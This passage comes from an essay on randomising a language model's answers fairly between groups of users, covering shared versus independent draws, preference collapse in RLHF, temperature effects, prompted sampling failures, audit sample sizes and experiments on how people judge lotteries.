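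Another of their tests supports the same conclusion. They compared the model's likelihoods with the ratings that 42 people gave to statements about abortion. The correlation rose as the model read more of each person's opinion, but was still fairly low with the full text. Blair and Larson therefore recommend treating the statements as material for discussion rather than binding decisions.

They keep the lottery and the single statement separate, but a developer could combine them by deleting every statement that falls below a floor for at least one person and maximising Nash welfare over the rest. The proof above holds for any fixed list of statements, so the resulting lottery is in the core relative to the remaining statements. With five responses, two groups of equal size and a floor of 0.2, this method selects the softened verdict a′ or the leaning account b′ with equal probability, as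 does ex ante maximin with the same floor.

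## What the random draw is in a deployed model

The lotteries discussed so far draw one response to one prompt. Developers maximise an expected reward that averages over much more, and two deployed models with the same expected reward can treat people very differently.

### Three averages in one number

The training objective in the survey by Halpern and colleagues averages rewards over the responses a policy might give to a prompt, and then over the prompts people might send. A group reward contains a further average, because it summarises many members. Written out in full, the expected reward of group g is

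E[r_g] = E_i E_x E_y [r_i(x, y)],

where i is a member of the group, x is a prompt and y is a response drawn from the policy. Only the average over y has anything to do with randomising answers.

A model that never randomises can give each group the same average welfare as a coin toss between the verdict a = (1, 0) and the balanced answer b = (0, 1). If half of all quarrels are about family and half about work, a model that always gives a verdict on family quarrels and a balanced answer on work quarrels gives each group an average of 0.5.

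This figure depends on what people ask. If 80 per cent of group 2's prompts are about family and 80 per cent of group 1's are about work, each group gets 0.2. The developer may not notice, because the standard objective uses a single distribution of prompts, and both groups still score 0.5 on the pooled prompts. Tossing a coin for every prompt gives each group 0.5 whatever its members ask about, an advantage of randomising that an example with one prompt cannot show.

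The average over a group's members can hide just as much. A model might give verdicts to people who write in English and balanced accounts to those who write in Spanish. If half of each group writes in each language, both groups again score 0.5. But the members of group 1 who write in English and the members of group 2 who write in Spanish always get the answer they want, and everyone else never does.

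### One coin or many

Suppose two developers both want to give the groups even chances. The first has the software toss a coin for every request. The second tosses one coin before training, then trains the model always to give the winning answer. Before any toss, each group expects 0.5 from each answer under either plan, so ex ante maximin ranks the plans equally. After the second developer's toss, one group gets 1 from every answer and the other gets 0 for as long as the model stays in use.

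The plans differ even for a single pair of users, one from each group, who send the same prompt. With a shared draw, exactly one of them gets the answer they prefer, so the lower of the two rewards is always 0. With independent draws, each user has a separate 50% chance, so the results (1, 1), (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, 0) are equally likely, and the lower reward averages 0.25.

The difference grows with the number of requests. If each group sends n requests and the draws are independent, a group's average reward has a standard deviation of 0.5/√n. The lower of the two group averages has an expected value of

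1/2 − (1/2) · C(2n, n) / 4^n ≈ 0.5 − 0.28/√n,

where C(2n, n) is the number of ways to choose n things out of 2n.

| Requests per group | Standard deviation, independent draws | Expected lower average, independent draws | Expected lower average, shared draw |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 100 | 0.05 | 0.472 | 0 |
| 10,000 | 0.005 | 0.497 | 0 |

When ex post maximin is applied to each group's average reward instead of to single answers, it favours independent draws over the compromise c = (0.4, 0.4) once each group has at least eight requests. Large groups get roughly their expected reward, so most of the conflict between the ex ante and ex post standards disappears at the level of groups.

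The inequality moves to individual users. Suppose a group has a million members who each send ten requests. The group's average reward has a standard deviation of 0.00016, but about 55,000 members get at most two good answers, and nearly 1,000 of them get none. Using the model more often evens out a person's luck only if their requests are about equally important. If one medical question matters to someone as much as their 99 other requests combined, their weighted average reward has a standard deviation of 0.25, compared with 0.05 if all 100 requests mattered equally.

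Real systems often fall between independent and shared draws. Gu, De and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs*, let Google's Gemini models run Python code to pick random numbers. Separate calls kept producing the same values, apparently because the environment that ran the code restarted from the same random seed each time. When the code took its seed from the clock instead, calls made at almost the same moment could still favour the same numbers, and users who believed they had separate draws would then share one.

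Draws can also be linked when one person uses a model repeatedly. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) describes an agent, a model that acts through tools, handling a refund dispute. One sampled token can change which tool the agent calls, and the result of that call affects everything the agent does afterwards. Later messages about the same refund are therefore not independent draws. The paper also notes that answers can vary for reasons other than sampling, such as retrieved documents, the state of a database or the time of day.

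Even a weak link matters in large numbers. If the rewards from any two of a group's requests have a correlation of ρ, the standard deviation of its average reward is

0.5 · √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n).

With ρ = 0.1, it never falls below 0.16, however many requests the group sends.

### One run or many

Researchers in multi-objective reinforcement learning, where a policy earns several kinds of reward at once, distinguish scalarised expected returns (SER) from expected scalarised returns (ESR). SER applies the welfare function to the average rewards, as ex ante maximin does. ESR applies it to the rewards from each run and then averages the results, as ex post maximin does.

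Hayes, Verstraeten and colleagues (2021), in *Expected Scalarised Returns Dominance*, choose between SER and ESR by asking whether the benefit comes from many runs of the policy or from one. Their example is a power plant with a limit on its emissions. If the limit applies to the whole year, clean days can make up for dirty ones, and SER is the right criterion. If the city fines the plant for every day above the limit, ESR is right. ESR is also right for a patient who has only one chance to choose a treatment.

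The choice between SER and ESR can reverse a ranking even when the environment is deterministic. In *Fairness in Cooperative Multi-objective Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning using Expected Utility*, Chouaki, Beynier and colleagues (2026) compare a certain (5, 5) with an even lottery over (11, 0) and (0, 11), using the product of the two rewards as the welfare function. SER applies this function to the expected rewards, so the lottery scores 5.5 × 5.5 = 30.25 and the certain option 25. ESR applies it to each outcome before averaging, so the lottery scores 0 and the certain option still scores 25. They argue for ESR where a system must perform reliably every time, such as when power plants have to supply every district of a city each day. In *Multi-Objective Categorical Deep Q-Networks*, Chouaki, Beynier and colleagues add that ESR penalises policies that favour different objectives in different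 runs, and that it suits decisions that are irreversible or impractical to repeat.

Peng, Tian and Fain (2025), in *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Preferences*, come closest to the problem of serving groups, because they treat each kind of reward as belonging to a different user. They note that ESR never exceeds SER when the welfare function is concave, which generalises the inequality proved earlier for the minimum.

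For a language model, the result of the test differs from person to person. Someone who asks about one quarrel in a lifetime has a single run, while someone who asks every week has many, and a good answer one week may make up for a bad one the week before. A group also has many runs, but they belong to different people, so SER is appropriate for the group only if one member's good answer compensates for another's bad one. The test cannot settle whether it does, because Hayes and colleagues have a single decision-maker in mind.

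A model that keeps a record of past answers can make each user's outcome depend less on luck. Peng and colleagues show that the best policy under ESR depends on the rewards collected so far. If welfare is the product of two users' total rewards, and those totals are currently (0, 10), adding (10, 0) raises welfare to 100, while adding (1, 1) raises it to only 11. A chat service can also use past answers without knowing which group each user belongs to. If it applies the alternation described earlier to each user separately, every user gets the kind of answer they prefer exactly half the time over an even number of requests.

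### How training narrows the lottery

All this assumes that the model gives each answer with the intended probability, but standard training tends to push the probabilities towards whatever the majority prefers. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) calls the extreme form "preference collapse", in which the model virtually ignores minority preferences. If 51 per cent of people prefer one answer and 49 per cent another, a policy that only maximises reward always gives the first. Xiao, Li and colleagues argue that KL regularisation does not correct this even if the reward model is perfect, because the penalty pulls the policy towards the reference model rather than towards people's preferences.

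Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, give a formula for two responses. If a share p of people prefers response y, the trained policy gives it a probability of

π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · p^(1/β).

Developers usually set the penalty weight β between 0.01 and 0.1, so training raises the odds in people's preferences to a power between 10 and 100. With equal reference probabilities and β = 0.1, an 80/20 split becomes a ratio of 4^10, or about a million to one. At β = 0.01, even a 51/49 split becomes 98/2.

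The formula applies to a single reward fitted to everyone's comparisons. Under ex ante maximin, as shown earlier, the lottery remains however small the penalty is, but this relies on weights that make a and b equally attractive. If training stops with weights of 0.51 and 0.49 instead of one half each, the weighted reward of a is 0.02 higher than that of b. The ratio of their probabilities is then e^(0.02/β), or 55/45 at β = 0.1 and 88/12 at β = 0.01. A developer who weakens the penalty to get higher rewards must therefore balance the weights more precisely.

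Both papers propose remedies based on entropy, a measure of how spread out a distribution is. Xiao and colleagues replace the KL penalty with an entropy bonus, which makes the probability of each response proportional to e^r. With two responses, each one's probability then equals the share of people who prefer it under the Bradley–Terry formula. In their tests, a measure of the distance between the trained policy and the reward model's preferences fell from 2.23 to 1.57 for Llama-2-7B, and from 1.16 to 0.68 for the smaller OPT-1.3B. Slocum and colleagues keep the pull towards the reference model but weight entropy separately, so that a developer can make answers more varied without moving the policy further from the reference model. They found that a moderate weight worked best, because quality declined as the policy came close to matching preferences exactly.

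These methods are designed to match the proportions of users' preferences, which is a different goal from protecting the worst-off group. If group 1 contains 80 per cent of users, a policy that matches preferences between a and b gives group 1 an expected reward of 0.8 and group 2 an expected reward of 0.2. Ex ante maximin gives each group 0.5.

### Decoding temperature

The software that turns probabilities into text can change the lottery again. Most systems have a setting called temperature, T. The software raises the probability of each possible next token to the power 1/T, then rescales the results to add up to 1. A temperature of 1 leaves the trained probabilities unchanged. Lower values shift probability toward the more likely tokens, and at 0 the software always picks the most likely one, which is called greedy decoding.

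An answer might depend on a single branching token that, at a temperature of 1, leads to a verdict 60 per cent of the time and a balanced account 40 per cent of the time. At a temperature of 0.5, the chances become 0.36/(0.36 + 0.16) and 0.16/(0.36 + 0.16), or about 69 and 31 per cent. Greedy decoding makes them 100 and 0. A company that lowers the temperature to make its chatbot more consistent therefore reduces group 2's chances, although the trained policy has not changed.

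An exactly even lottery decided at a single token stays even at any temperature above 0, because equal probabilities stay equal. If the choice is spread over several tokens, changing the temperature can change the odds. Suppose the first token is "Your" with probability 0.7 and "Both" with probability 0.3. "Both" always leads to a balanced account. "Your" leads to a verdict five times in seven and to a balanced account otherwise, so each kind of answer has an overall probability of one half. At a temperature of 0.5, the probability of "Your" rises to 0.84 and the probability of a verdict after it rises to 0.86. The overall probability of a verdict is then 0.73, and greedy decoding always gives a verdict.

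Slocum and colleagues contrast this with applying a temperature to whole responses, which their method approximates through training. A whole-response temperature keeps individual responses in the same order of likelihood, but it can make a less likely kind of response the more likely one. For example, the verdict could have a total probability of 0.6 spread evenly over four wordings, while the balanced account has 0.4 in a single wording. A temperature of 0.5 would then raise the balanced account's probability to 0.64. A developer who wants a particular lottery between kinds of answer therefore has to measure their probabilities at the settings users will have.

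### Asking a model to randomise

A developer could skip training and write the lottery into the prompt, for example by telling the model to give a verdict half the time. Several studies from 2026 tested whether models can follow such instructions when each call is separate.

| Model | Instruction | Result |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | A with 70%, B with 30% | A in all 200 calls |
| GPT-4o | a random whole number from 1 to 100 | 42 in 78% of calls |
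| Gemini 3.1 Pro | one of four servers, with equal chances | 0.2%, 29.7%, 70.0% and 0.1% over 1,024 calls |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | heads with 0.5% | a 67.8% chance of heads |

The GPT-4o results come from Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*. The model had interpreted the instruction correctly, since its single answer switched from A to B when they swapped the two percentages. It also described the distribution accurately when they asked for a description in one call instead of a draw. They measured error by total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities. Across five tasks, the error averaged 0.03 for descriptions and at least 0.43 for every method that drew one answer per call, including step-by-step reasoning.

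Much of the failure comes from the training that turns a raw model into an assistant. In OLMo-2, a model whose developers released every intermediate version, Jang and colleagues found that the error rose from 0.24 after pre-training to 0.32 after fine-tuning on good answers, 0.41 after training on preferences and 0.44 after reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. More training alone does not explain the increase, because a version of Qwen2.5 further trained extensively on code sampled about as well as the original. When Jang and colleagues added the weight changes from instruction training to a base model in stages, the error grew with the fraction added.

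Raising the temperature cannot correct probabilities this lopsided. Jang and colleagues calculate that some of GPT-4o's choices would need a temperature of about 17 to produce a 70/30 split, but the highest available setting is 2. In the server test by Gu and colleagues, the model was supposed to choose between servers with equal probability so that an attacker could not guess which one it would inspect. An attacker would have succeeded 75 per cent of the time against perfect randomising, but one who had studied the patterns in the model's choices would have succeeded between 96.6 and 99.9 per cent of the time against the three Gemini models tested.

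Tests on harder distributions give similar results. *UnpredictaBench* (Abaskohi, Dabiriaghdam and colleagues, 2026) gave models 448 problems that called for a random result, from throwing dice to predicting the output of a program. A model's score is how often a statistical test could not distinguish 100 of its answers from genuine draws. NVIDIA's Nemotron-3 Super scored highest at 33 per cent, while GPT-5.4 scored 15 per cent and Claude Sonnet 4.6 about 5 per cent. Raising the temperature from 0.1 to 1.2 lifted Nemotron's score on the text and code problems from 5 to 40 per cent, so a higher temperature helps but does not solve the problem.

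These failures occur when a model must read a distribution and adjust its own probabilities to match. They should not count against a lottery trained into the policy, which consists of token probabilities that the software samples accurately. They do show that prompting is a poor way to run a fairness lottery, and that ordinary post-training makes it harder to keep several answers likely.

Some apparent randomness may also be a fixed response to wording. Jang and colleagues gave GPT-4o survey questions along with descriptions of imaginary respondents. For 57 per cent of the respondent-question pairs, it gave the same answer in all 50 calls. Shuffling the options and rephrasing the questions produced more variety and brought the results closer to those of real surveys. If a chatbot behaves like this, its answers can look evenly mixed across the population even though each user's way of writing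 determines which kind of answer they get, as language did in the earlier example.

The simplest remedy is to make the draw outside the model. Gu and colleagues put a random number between 0 and 1 into the prompt and asked for a sample based on it. Qwen models with at least 4 billion parameters picked evenly from ten digits by dividing the interval into equal parts and checking which part the number fell in. For the siblings, the software could pick a number and ask the model for a verdict if it is below 0.5 and a balanced account if it is above. The model then only has to follow a plain instruction, and the developer can decide who shares a draw.

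Training can also improve a model's own sampling, as Arabi, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Sample What You Say*, found. They used a common reinforcement learning algorithm that generates a batch of answers to each prompt and reinforces those that score above the batch's average. Scoring the batch as a whole teaches the model nothing, because every answer gets the same score and none is above average. They therefore score each answer by

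A_i = 2(q(x_i) − p_i),

where q(x_i) is the intended probability of that answer and p_i is its share of the other answers in the batch. If a batch of 64 contains 40 verdicts and 24 balanced accounts when the target is an even split, each verdict scores −0.24 and each balanced account +0.27. Training then makes balanced accounts more likely.

With a model of 1.5 billion parameters, this method removed 36 per cent of the error on types of distribution not included in its training. Choosing the best temperature separately for each target, with knowledge of the right answer, removed 19 per cent. On opinion surveys and draws from an urn, which were kinds of task used in training, the improvement was 80 to 92 per cent, but the model's score on a test of general knowledge fell by about two points. The method needs a finite list of outcomes, so a developer would first have to sort free-text responses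 into kinds, such as verdicts and balanced accounts. Arabi and colleagues leave that extension to future work.

### A mixture of several policies

Another way to protect a lottery is to spread it over several models. Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, learn a small set of reward functions with weights that add up to 1. The set is pairwise calibrated if, for any two responses, the total weight of the functions that score the first higher equals the share of annotators who prefer it. It is ε-pairwise calibrated if the average squared difference between these two figures is at most ε.

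If 60 per cent of annotators prefer a to b, a single reward function must still rank one of them higher. Its best prediction is that everyone prefers a, which gives a squared error of 0.4² = 0.16. Two functions with opposite rankings, weighted 0.6 and 0.4, together have no error on this pair. Halpern and colleagues prove that the number of functions needed for an average error of ε grows only in proportion to 1/ε, regardless of the number of annotators.

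The method builds the set one function at a time, fitting each to the disagreement that the earlier ones leave unexplained and then readjusting all the weights. On four datasets, two to four functions were enough to beat the best possible single ranking on new prompts, and the gains levelled off at about six. The method needs several judgements of each pair of responses, but many datasets keep only the majority's choice.

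The developer then trains a policy on each reward function. Halpern and colleagues suggest, as one way of using these policies, picking one at random for each request, with probabilities equal to the weights. This lottery happens outside the models, so neither preference collapse within a policy nor a low temperature can change its odds. Even if each policy always gives its most probable answer, users still get answer a 60 per cent of the time and answer b 40 per cent. The evidence for this use is indirect, because Halpern and colleagues measured the calibration of the reward functions but did not train the separate policies. To check that the functions differed, they compared the functions' rankings of 100 responses to each of 50 prompts.

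Like the entropy methods, calibration aims for proportions. A developer who prefers ex ante maximin could keep the policies and change the odds from 60/40 to 50/50, but this works only if each reward function corresponds to a group, which nothing guarantees. The method does not record who made which comparison, and very different populations can produce the same figures. Suppose annotators split evenly on every pair among three responses. They might form two opposed groups of equal size, one ranking the responses in the reverse order of the other, or they might form no such groups, with all six possible orders equally common.

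Neither calibration nor a maximal lottery accounts for how strongly people feel. Halpern and colleagues do not recommend calibration for every question. They think a neutral answer or a refusal is often safer than a draw from the range of public opinion when a question is highly contested or sensitive.

### How many samples an audit needs

An auditor who wants to know a group's expected reward can sample responses, score them with the group's reward function and take the average. To be within a margin ε of the true figure with 95 per cent confidence, the auditor needs about

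n = (1.96 σ / ε)²

independent samples, where σ is the standard deviation of the reward for one response. For an even lottery between 0 and 1, σ is 0.5, the largest value possible for rewards in that range. The last column of the table uses Hoeffding's inequality, which gives a guarantee for any rewards between 0 and 1 without assuming that the average follows a bell curve.

| Margin of error | Samples, even lottery | Samples, guaranteed for any rewards from 0 to 1 |
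|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 97 | 185 |
| 0.05 | 385 | 738 |
| 0.01 | 9,604 | 18,445 |

The auditor can use the same responses for every group by scoring each response with every group's reward function. Guaranteeing a margin of 0.05 takes 877 samples for two groups at once, compared with 738 for one. The margin covers only sampling error, so collecting more responses doesn't correct errors in the reward functions.

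Even a perfect lottery looks slightly uneven in a finite sample. With 100 draws from an even lottery over a and b, the share of verdicts for a differs from one half by 0.04 on average. The lower of the two groups' average rewards will therefore be about 0.46, and an auditor who expects 0.5 could wrongly conclude that the model favours one side. Arabi and colleagues allow for this by subtracting the error a perfect sampler would make with the same number of draws.

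Small audits can also miss large faults. In tests by Abaskohi and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.6 passed the statistical test on 98 per cent of the problems when the test used two answers, on 77 per cent with ten and on 5 per cent with 100. An auditor needs about 194 draws to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that a supposedly even lottery is 60/40, and about 783 draws if it is 55/45.

How the auditor spreads the samples across prompts matters as much as how many there are. One response to each of 385 randomly chosen prompts is enough to estimate the overall average, but the auditor needs two responses to each prompt to distinguish a coin toss from a model that always sides with one group on half the topics and with the other group on the rest. Under an even lottery, the two answers are of the same kind about half the time, so 50 prompts should produce about 25 matches, with a standard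 deviation of 3.5. A model that takes sides by topic would produce 50 matches. The auditor also has to vary the wording to detect answers that depend on a user's language or style, and send requests from different accounts and at different times to detect shared draws.

Checking a floor is harder, because the worst answers may be rare. If 2,995 draws contain no answer below the floor, the auditor can be 95 per cent confident that fewer than one answer in 1,000 falls below it. No number of draws can show that such answers never occur.

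Sampling also cannot detect whether the developer tossed a coin before training to decide which group the model would favor. The finished model gives the same answer every time, as it would if the developer had preferred that group. Only a record of the toss made before anyone knew the result could show that the other group had a chance.

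## How people judge decisions made by lot

Peter Diamond's case for the coin toss assumes that a chance of winning is worth something to Bob even if he loses. To test whether people act on this assumption, economists have let them share chances of winning a prize instead of the prize itself.

### Sharing chances instead of money

Most of these tests adapt the dictator game, in which one person, the dictator, divides a sum with a stranger who has no say. Le Lec (2019), in *Essais en économie expérimentale et comportementale*, reprints an experiment that Krawczyk and Le Lec ran in Amsterdam in 2007 with 128 people, mostly students. Each dictator had ten tokens to keep or give away, and what a token was worth changed between rounds. In one version, each token was worth a tenth of a €20 prize. In another, each token gave a 10 per cent chance of winning €20, and a single roll of a die decided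 which of the two players won. In a third, each player had a separate roll, so both, one or neither could win. Further rounds used unequal prizes.

A dictator who cares only about outcomes, and would rather win than lose, has no reason to share when only one player can win. Giving away a token makes (0, 20) more likely and (20, 0) less likely, and the two results are equally unequal. A dictator who cares only about chances should give the same number of tokens in both dice versions, because a token changes each player's chance by the same amount in both.

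About half the dictators behaved selfishly throughout. Another 35 gave something when the tokens were money. In the €20 rounds, these 35 gave an average of 2.43 tokens of money, 1.98 chances when the rolls were separate, and 1.34 chances when only one player could win. Neither kind of dictator described above would give in this pattern. Taken at face value, the averages show that these 35 still gave a little over half as much when sharing could no longer make the outcomes more equal.

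That fraction is probably too low, because Krawczyk and Le Lec picked these 35 people by their gifts of money, which biases the comparison towards the money version. The comparison between the two dice versions avoids this problem, but the evidence for a difference is borderline. Across all prizes and dictators, separate rolls raised gifts by only 0.21 tokens, which could easily be chance.

Individuals also differed. Thirty-two per cent of the 35 clearly responded to chances alone and 15 per cent to outcomes alone. Another 25 per cent fitted both descriptions, because they gave little in either dice version, and 28 per cent fitted neither.

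Brock, Lange and Ozbay (2012), in *Dictating the Risk*, ran similar games with 76 dictators and 76 recipients at the University of Maryland. They added versions in which the dictator kept money for certain and only the recipient faced a lottery. Each dictator divided 100 tokens worth $10 in total, and each recipient guessed how many tokens the dictator would give.

| What the tokens were worth | Average gift | Dictators who gave nothing | Average gift that recipients expected |
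|---|---|---|---|
| Money for both | 21.1 | 50% | 21.4 |
| Chances of $10, one winner | 18.2 | 57% | 15.7 |
| Chances of $10, separate draws | 16.3 | 54% | 22.7 |
| Money for the dictator, chances of $10 for the recipient | 15.6 | 49% | 21.3 |
| Money for the dictator, chances of $5 for the recipient | 15.4 | 39% | 23.5 |

The dictators were almost as generous with chances of a single prize as with money, and the difference was not statistically significant. They gave no more when the draws were separate than when there was a single winner, so the Amsterdam result did not recur. The recipients had expected them to give more with separate draws, and their guesses were 7 tokens higher in that case. People may therefore overestimate how much others care about outcomes.

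These games also test Saito's model, which takes a weighted average of ex ante and ex post welfare. In this model, a dictator with typical aversion to inequality gives away either none or exactly half of the chances of winning a single prize. Of the 33 dictators who gave something in the one-winner game, 12 gave half, 15 gave less and 6 gave more. A high weight on ex ante welfare can explain why so many gave at all, but not the amounts most of them gave.

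In a further task, dictators chose how to divide risk between themselves and the recipient, without changing either person's expected payment. At one extreme, the dictator had a safe $5 and the recipient had an even chance of $10 or nothing. At the other, the positions were reversed. Dictators who had given more money in the ordinary game tended to divide the risk more equally.

### A dispute about hidden selfishness

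The clearest drop in the table came when only the recipient faced a lottery. Brock and colleagues took this as evidence that people care about outcomes as well as chances, since the expected payments had not changed. Krawczyk and Le Lec argued in a 2016 comment that two other explanations fit the data. Dictators may think that a 1 per cent chance of $10 is worth less to a cautious recipient than 10 cents, in which case giving tokens away is wasteful. They may also give less because a recipient who gets nothing from a lottery cannot tell whether the dictator was mean or the draw was unlucky.

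The last row of the table supports the second explanation. A dictator who gave 50 tokens in that version guaranteed each player $5, as in the ordinary game. Yet only 9 dictators did so, compared with 17 in the ordinary game, where the recipient could usually work out how much the dictator had given. Concern for equal outcomes cannot account for this difference. Brock, Lange and Ozbay (2016) replied to the comment, also under the title *Dictating the Risk*. Both teams think that chances and outcomes matter, but they disagree about how well this experiment shows it.

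Chatbot users are in the same position as these recipients because they see the answer but not the draw. If they suspect the developer of favouritism, they have little reason to believe that it ran a fair lottery.

### Luck, choice and redistribution

All these dictators could have kept what they gave away. A developer choosing between two groups of users usually has no such stake, so the decisions of impartial people are a better guide. In *Just Luck*, Cappelen, Konow and colleagues (2013) studied both impartial spectators and people with money at stake. Participants chose between safe and risky options, and could redistribute the earnings once the results were known. Many judged fairness only by the opportunities people had started with, but most favoured some redistribution afterwards. Many also distinguished inequalities due to luck from those due to people's own choices. Spectators and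 people with a stake showed the same pattern.

Someone who sends a prompt to a chatbot has not chosen to gamble, so getting a bad answer is a matter of luck. If the same attitudes apply, most people would want the developer to help the users who got bad answers, even if the odds were fair. That could be as simple as offering a second answer.

### Fair before the draw, and fair again after it

In *When Fair Isn't Fair*, Andreoni, Aydin and colleagues (2020) asked participants to divide lottery tickets between two poor families in Kenya. One of 20 tickets would win $10 for the family that held it. A computer had already allocated ten, often unevenly, and the participant allocated the other ten. The experiments took place at the University of California, San Diego, and involved 702 people.

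If the computer gives 8 tickets to family A and 2 to family B, a participant can make the overall chances even by giving 2 to A and 8 to B. About two thirds of first choices evened the overall chances. The participant then learns that the winning ticket is among their own ten, but not which one it is, so family B now has an 80 per cent chance. Most participants revised their choice when unexpectedly given the opportunity, usually to five tickets each. Across 239 participants, the most common pattern, in 44 per cent of cases, was to equalise the overall chances first and then split their ten tickets evenly. Participants equalised the overall chances and kept that allocation in only 17 per cent of cases.

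The revision makes the overall chances uneven again, as the second toss that Benjamin wanted would have done. The mother in Machina's example, who refused him, behaves like the minority who kept the chances even.

The participants cared how the tickets were divided. Andreoni and colleagues offered another group a larger prize if they moved all ten tickets to the family they had given fewer. Three quarters refused when the bonus was 10 cents, and 47 per cent still refused when it was $5, which raised the prize by half.

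The reversals have two plausible explanations. Participants might care about overall chances at first and be tempted away from this goal later, in which case they should want to prevent themselves from revising. Or they might follow a simple rule of treating the families equally, and apply it to whichever tickets are in play at the time. They would then want to keep the option to revise.

To find out, Andreoni and colleagues let 72 participants experience several revisions and then offered to remove the option to revise. Participants gave it up 41 per cent of the time, kept it 30 per cent of the time and otherwise said they did not care. This seems to favour the first explanation, but most of those who gave up the option did not need to. Participants who had never revised gave it up more than 65 per cent of the time, perhaps to avoid confirming their choices twice. Those who had twice switched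 from even overall chances to an even split gave it up only 17 per cent of the time and kept it more than half the time.

In another test, 46 other participants had to say before the draw how to divide their ten tickets if one of those tickets won. They could have repeated their original allocation, which already determined who would win with each ticket. But only 16 per cent of the instructions kept the overall chances even, while 57 per cent divided the tickets evenly. Participants planned this reversal in advance, so temptation cannot explain it. In written comments from the main experiment, several people said their second choice followed the same logic as the first, and nobody mentioned a conflict. Andreoni and colleagues conclude that most people apply a consistent rule of equal treatment without considering how it affects the overall chances.

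Only one family could win the $10, so the even split was a second fair lottery and not evidence of a switch from caring about chances to caring about outcomes. But Andreoni and colleagues found similar reversals when participants could divide the money itself. A coin selected either a fixed division or the participant's own, and participants could revise theirs after learning that the coin had selected it. In this version, an even split gives both sides the same amount. Revising to an even split resembles a model's switch to a compromise after tossing a coin for the opening of its answer, which left both groups worse off in the earlier two-turn example.

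People's judgments of a lottery therefore depend on when they are asked. If a developer describes an even lottery between a verdict and a balanced account before anyone has used the model, users may well call it fair. The same users may want a different policy once they have seen an answer, which is when they normally judge a chatbot.

### Tossing a coin between equally good models

Two AI systems can match human experts' judgments equally often and still give different answers about a particular person, which computer scientists call multiplicity. Some philosophers recommend settling such cases at random, partly because a job applicant whom one system wrongly rejects would otherwise lose every job that employers use it to fill. Meyer, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Perceptions of the Fairness Impacts of Multiplicity in Machine Learning*, asked members of the public what they thought.

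The analysis covered answers from 358 adults in the United States. Each person read about one of eight tasks, such as detecting tumours, selecting people for tax audits or upgrading airline passengers, and then made eight choices between pairs of methods for settling disagreements between two systems. The methods were to ask a human expert, train a more complex model, keep using the original model, choose at random, default to the good outcome for the person affected, or default to the bad one. Some carried a small extra cost.

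Participants chose the human expert in 79.5 per cent of the comparisons that included one, and randomisation in 27.9 per cent of those that included it. Only defaulting to the bad outcome was about as unpopular as randomisation. Some of the alternatives were attractive, so these figures do not show that people would reject randomisation if nothing better were available. But participants also preferred keeping the original model to randomisation, even though the original model is just as arbitrary to someone who deals with it once.

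Meyer and colleagues suggest that participants imagined repeated encounters, or valued predictable decisions for which somebody is accountable. If so, the result is awkward for a developer who favours independent draws. Participants preferred always using one model to making a new draw for each case, even though always using one model resembles a shared draw in that the same people may lose every time.

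People often accept lotteries as fair, yet the survey's participants strongly disliked randomisation. Meyer and colleagues tentatively suggest that when machine learning is involved, people may think there must be some way to learn the best allocation, so chance seems too crude. They did not test this explanation. They had also expected randomisation to be more acceptable for tasks without a clear right answer, but found no significant difference. A developer therefore cannot assume that users will accept a random answer to a question just because no answer is correct. However, the survey's uncertain tasks were decisions such as whether to put an employee on probation, and people may feel differently about matters of taste.

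Participants objected more to deciding by coin flip than to the arbitrariness the coin flip was supposed to remedy. Learning that a second, equally accurate model existed did not change how fair they rated the system overall, but it made them slightly less confident that its decisions would be good and slightly more willing to see it used.

### When the good is not scarce

Survey participants were more open to random choice when there was not enough for everyone. Before seeing Meyer and colleagues' list of methods, participants described in their own words how to settle disagreements. Many proposed a random choice for airline upgrades, and a few did so for tax audits and for moving passengers off full flights. For tumour detection, preventive care and job probation, more than 80 per cent mentioned a human expert. In the paired comparisons, randomisation was about 11 percentage points more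 popular for rewards than for punishments.

Giving one user a verdict doesn't reduce the number available to others, so people's willingness to draw lots for a seat or a $10 donation is weak evidence that they would accept a lottery over answers to separate users. It is better evidence about cases where two people must share one answer, such as the siblings who let a model settle their quarrel, because only one of them can get the answer they want.

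Answers also differ from prizes because people rely on them as advice. The fact that another ticket could have won gives people no reason to trust a raffle less, but Meyer and colleagues cite earlier research in which people trusted a generative AI model less after seeing it produce conflicting outputs. If one sibling receives a verdict and then learns that the other received a balanced account of the same quarrel, they have a reason to doubt both answers, even if the draw was fair.

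## Whether to randomise answers across users

A user who loses a fair lottery can still ask why the model did not give them the better answer. The philosopher John Broome offers the best-known account of when a lottery is enough to meet that complaint. He was writing about goods such as kidneys, and a chatbot's answers differ from these in ways that usually weaken the case for a lottery.

### Claims and chances

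For Broome, a person has a claim to a good when fairness requires giving it to them. Need, merit and desert can all create claims. Jain, Creel and Wilson (2024), in *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized*, distinguish claims from benefits and rights. When benefits are summed, a larger benefit to one person outweighs a smaller one to another, but a claim remains even when it isn't met. If a hospital gives its only kidney to one of two identical patients, the other still had an equal claim to it. A right is enough by itself to determine what must happen, whereas the force of a claim depends on how strong other people's claims are.

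When two patients have equal claims to one kidney, simply giving it to one of them overrides the other's claim. A lottery gives both patients what Broome calls "surrogate satisfaction", since a chance of the kidney is the next best thing to the kidney itself. This provides a reason for Diamond's preference for the coin toss, which gives some weight to the loser's claim.

Broome applies the idea to unequal claims too. He finds it implausible that fairness should demand equal chances when claims are equal but no chance for a claim that is slightly weaker. He therefore recommends chances in proportion to the strength of the claims. If two patients' claims depend on their probabilities of surviving the operation, 0.51 and 0.49, their chances of getting it should be 51 and 49 per cent.

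Brad Hooker objected that the rule goes wrong when claims are very unequal. If two patients have survival probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01, the second would win one draw in a hundred, and the first would have good reason to call that result unfair. Jain and colleagues accept the objection and suggest giving part of the supply directly to the strongest claimants, then allocating the rest by weighted lottery among people near the cut-off.

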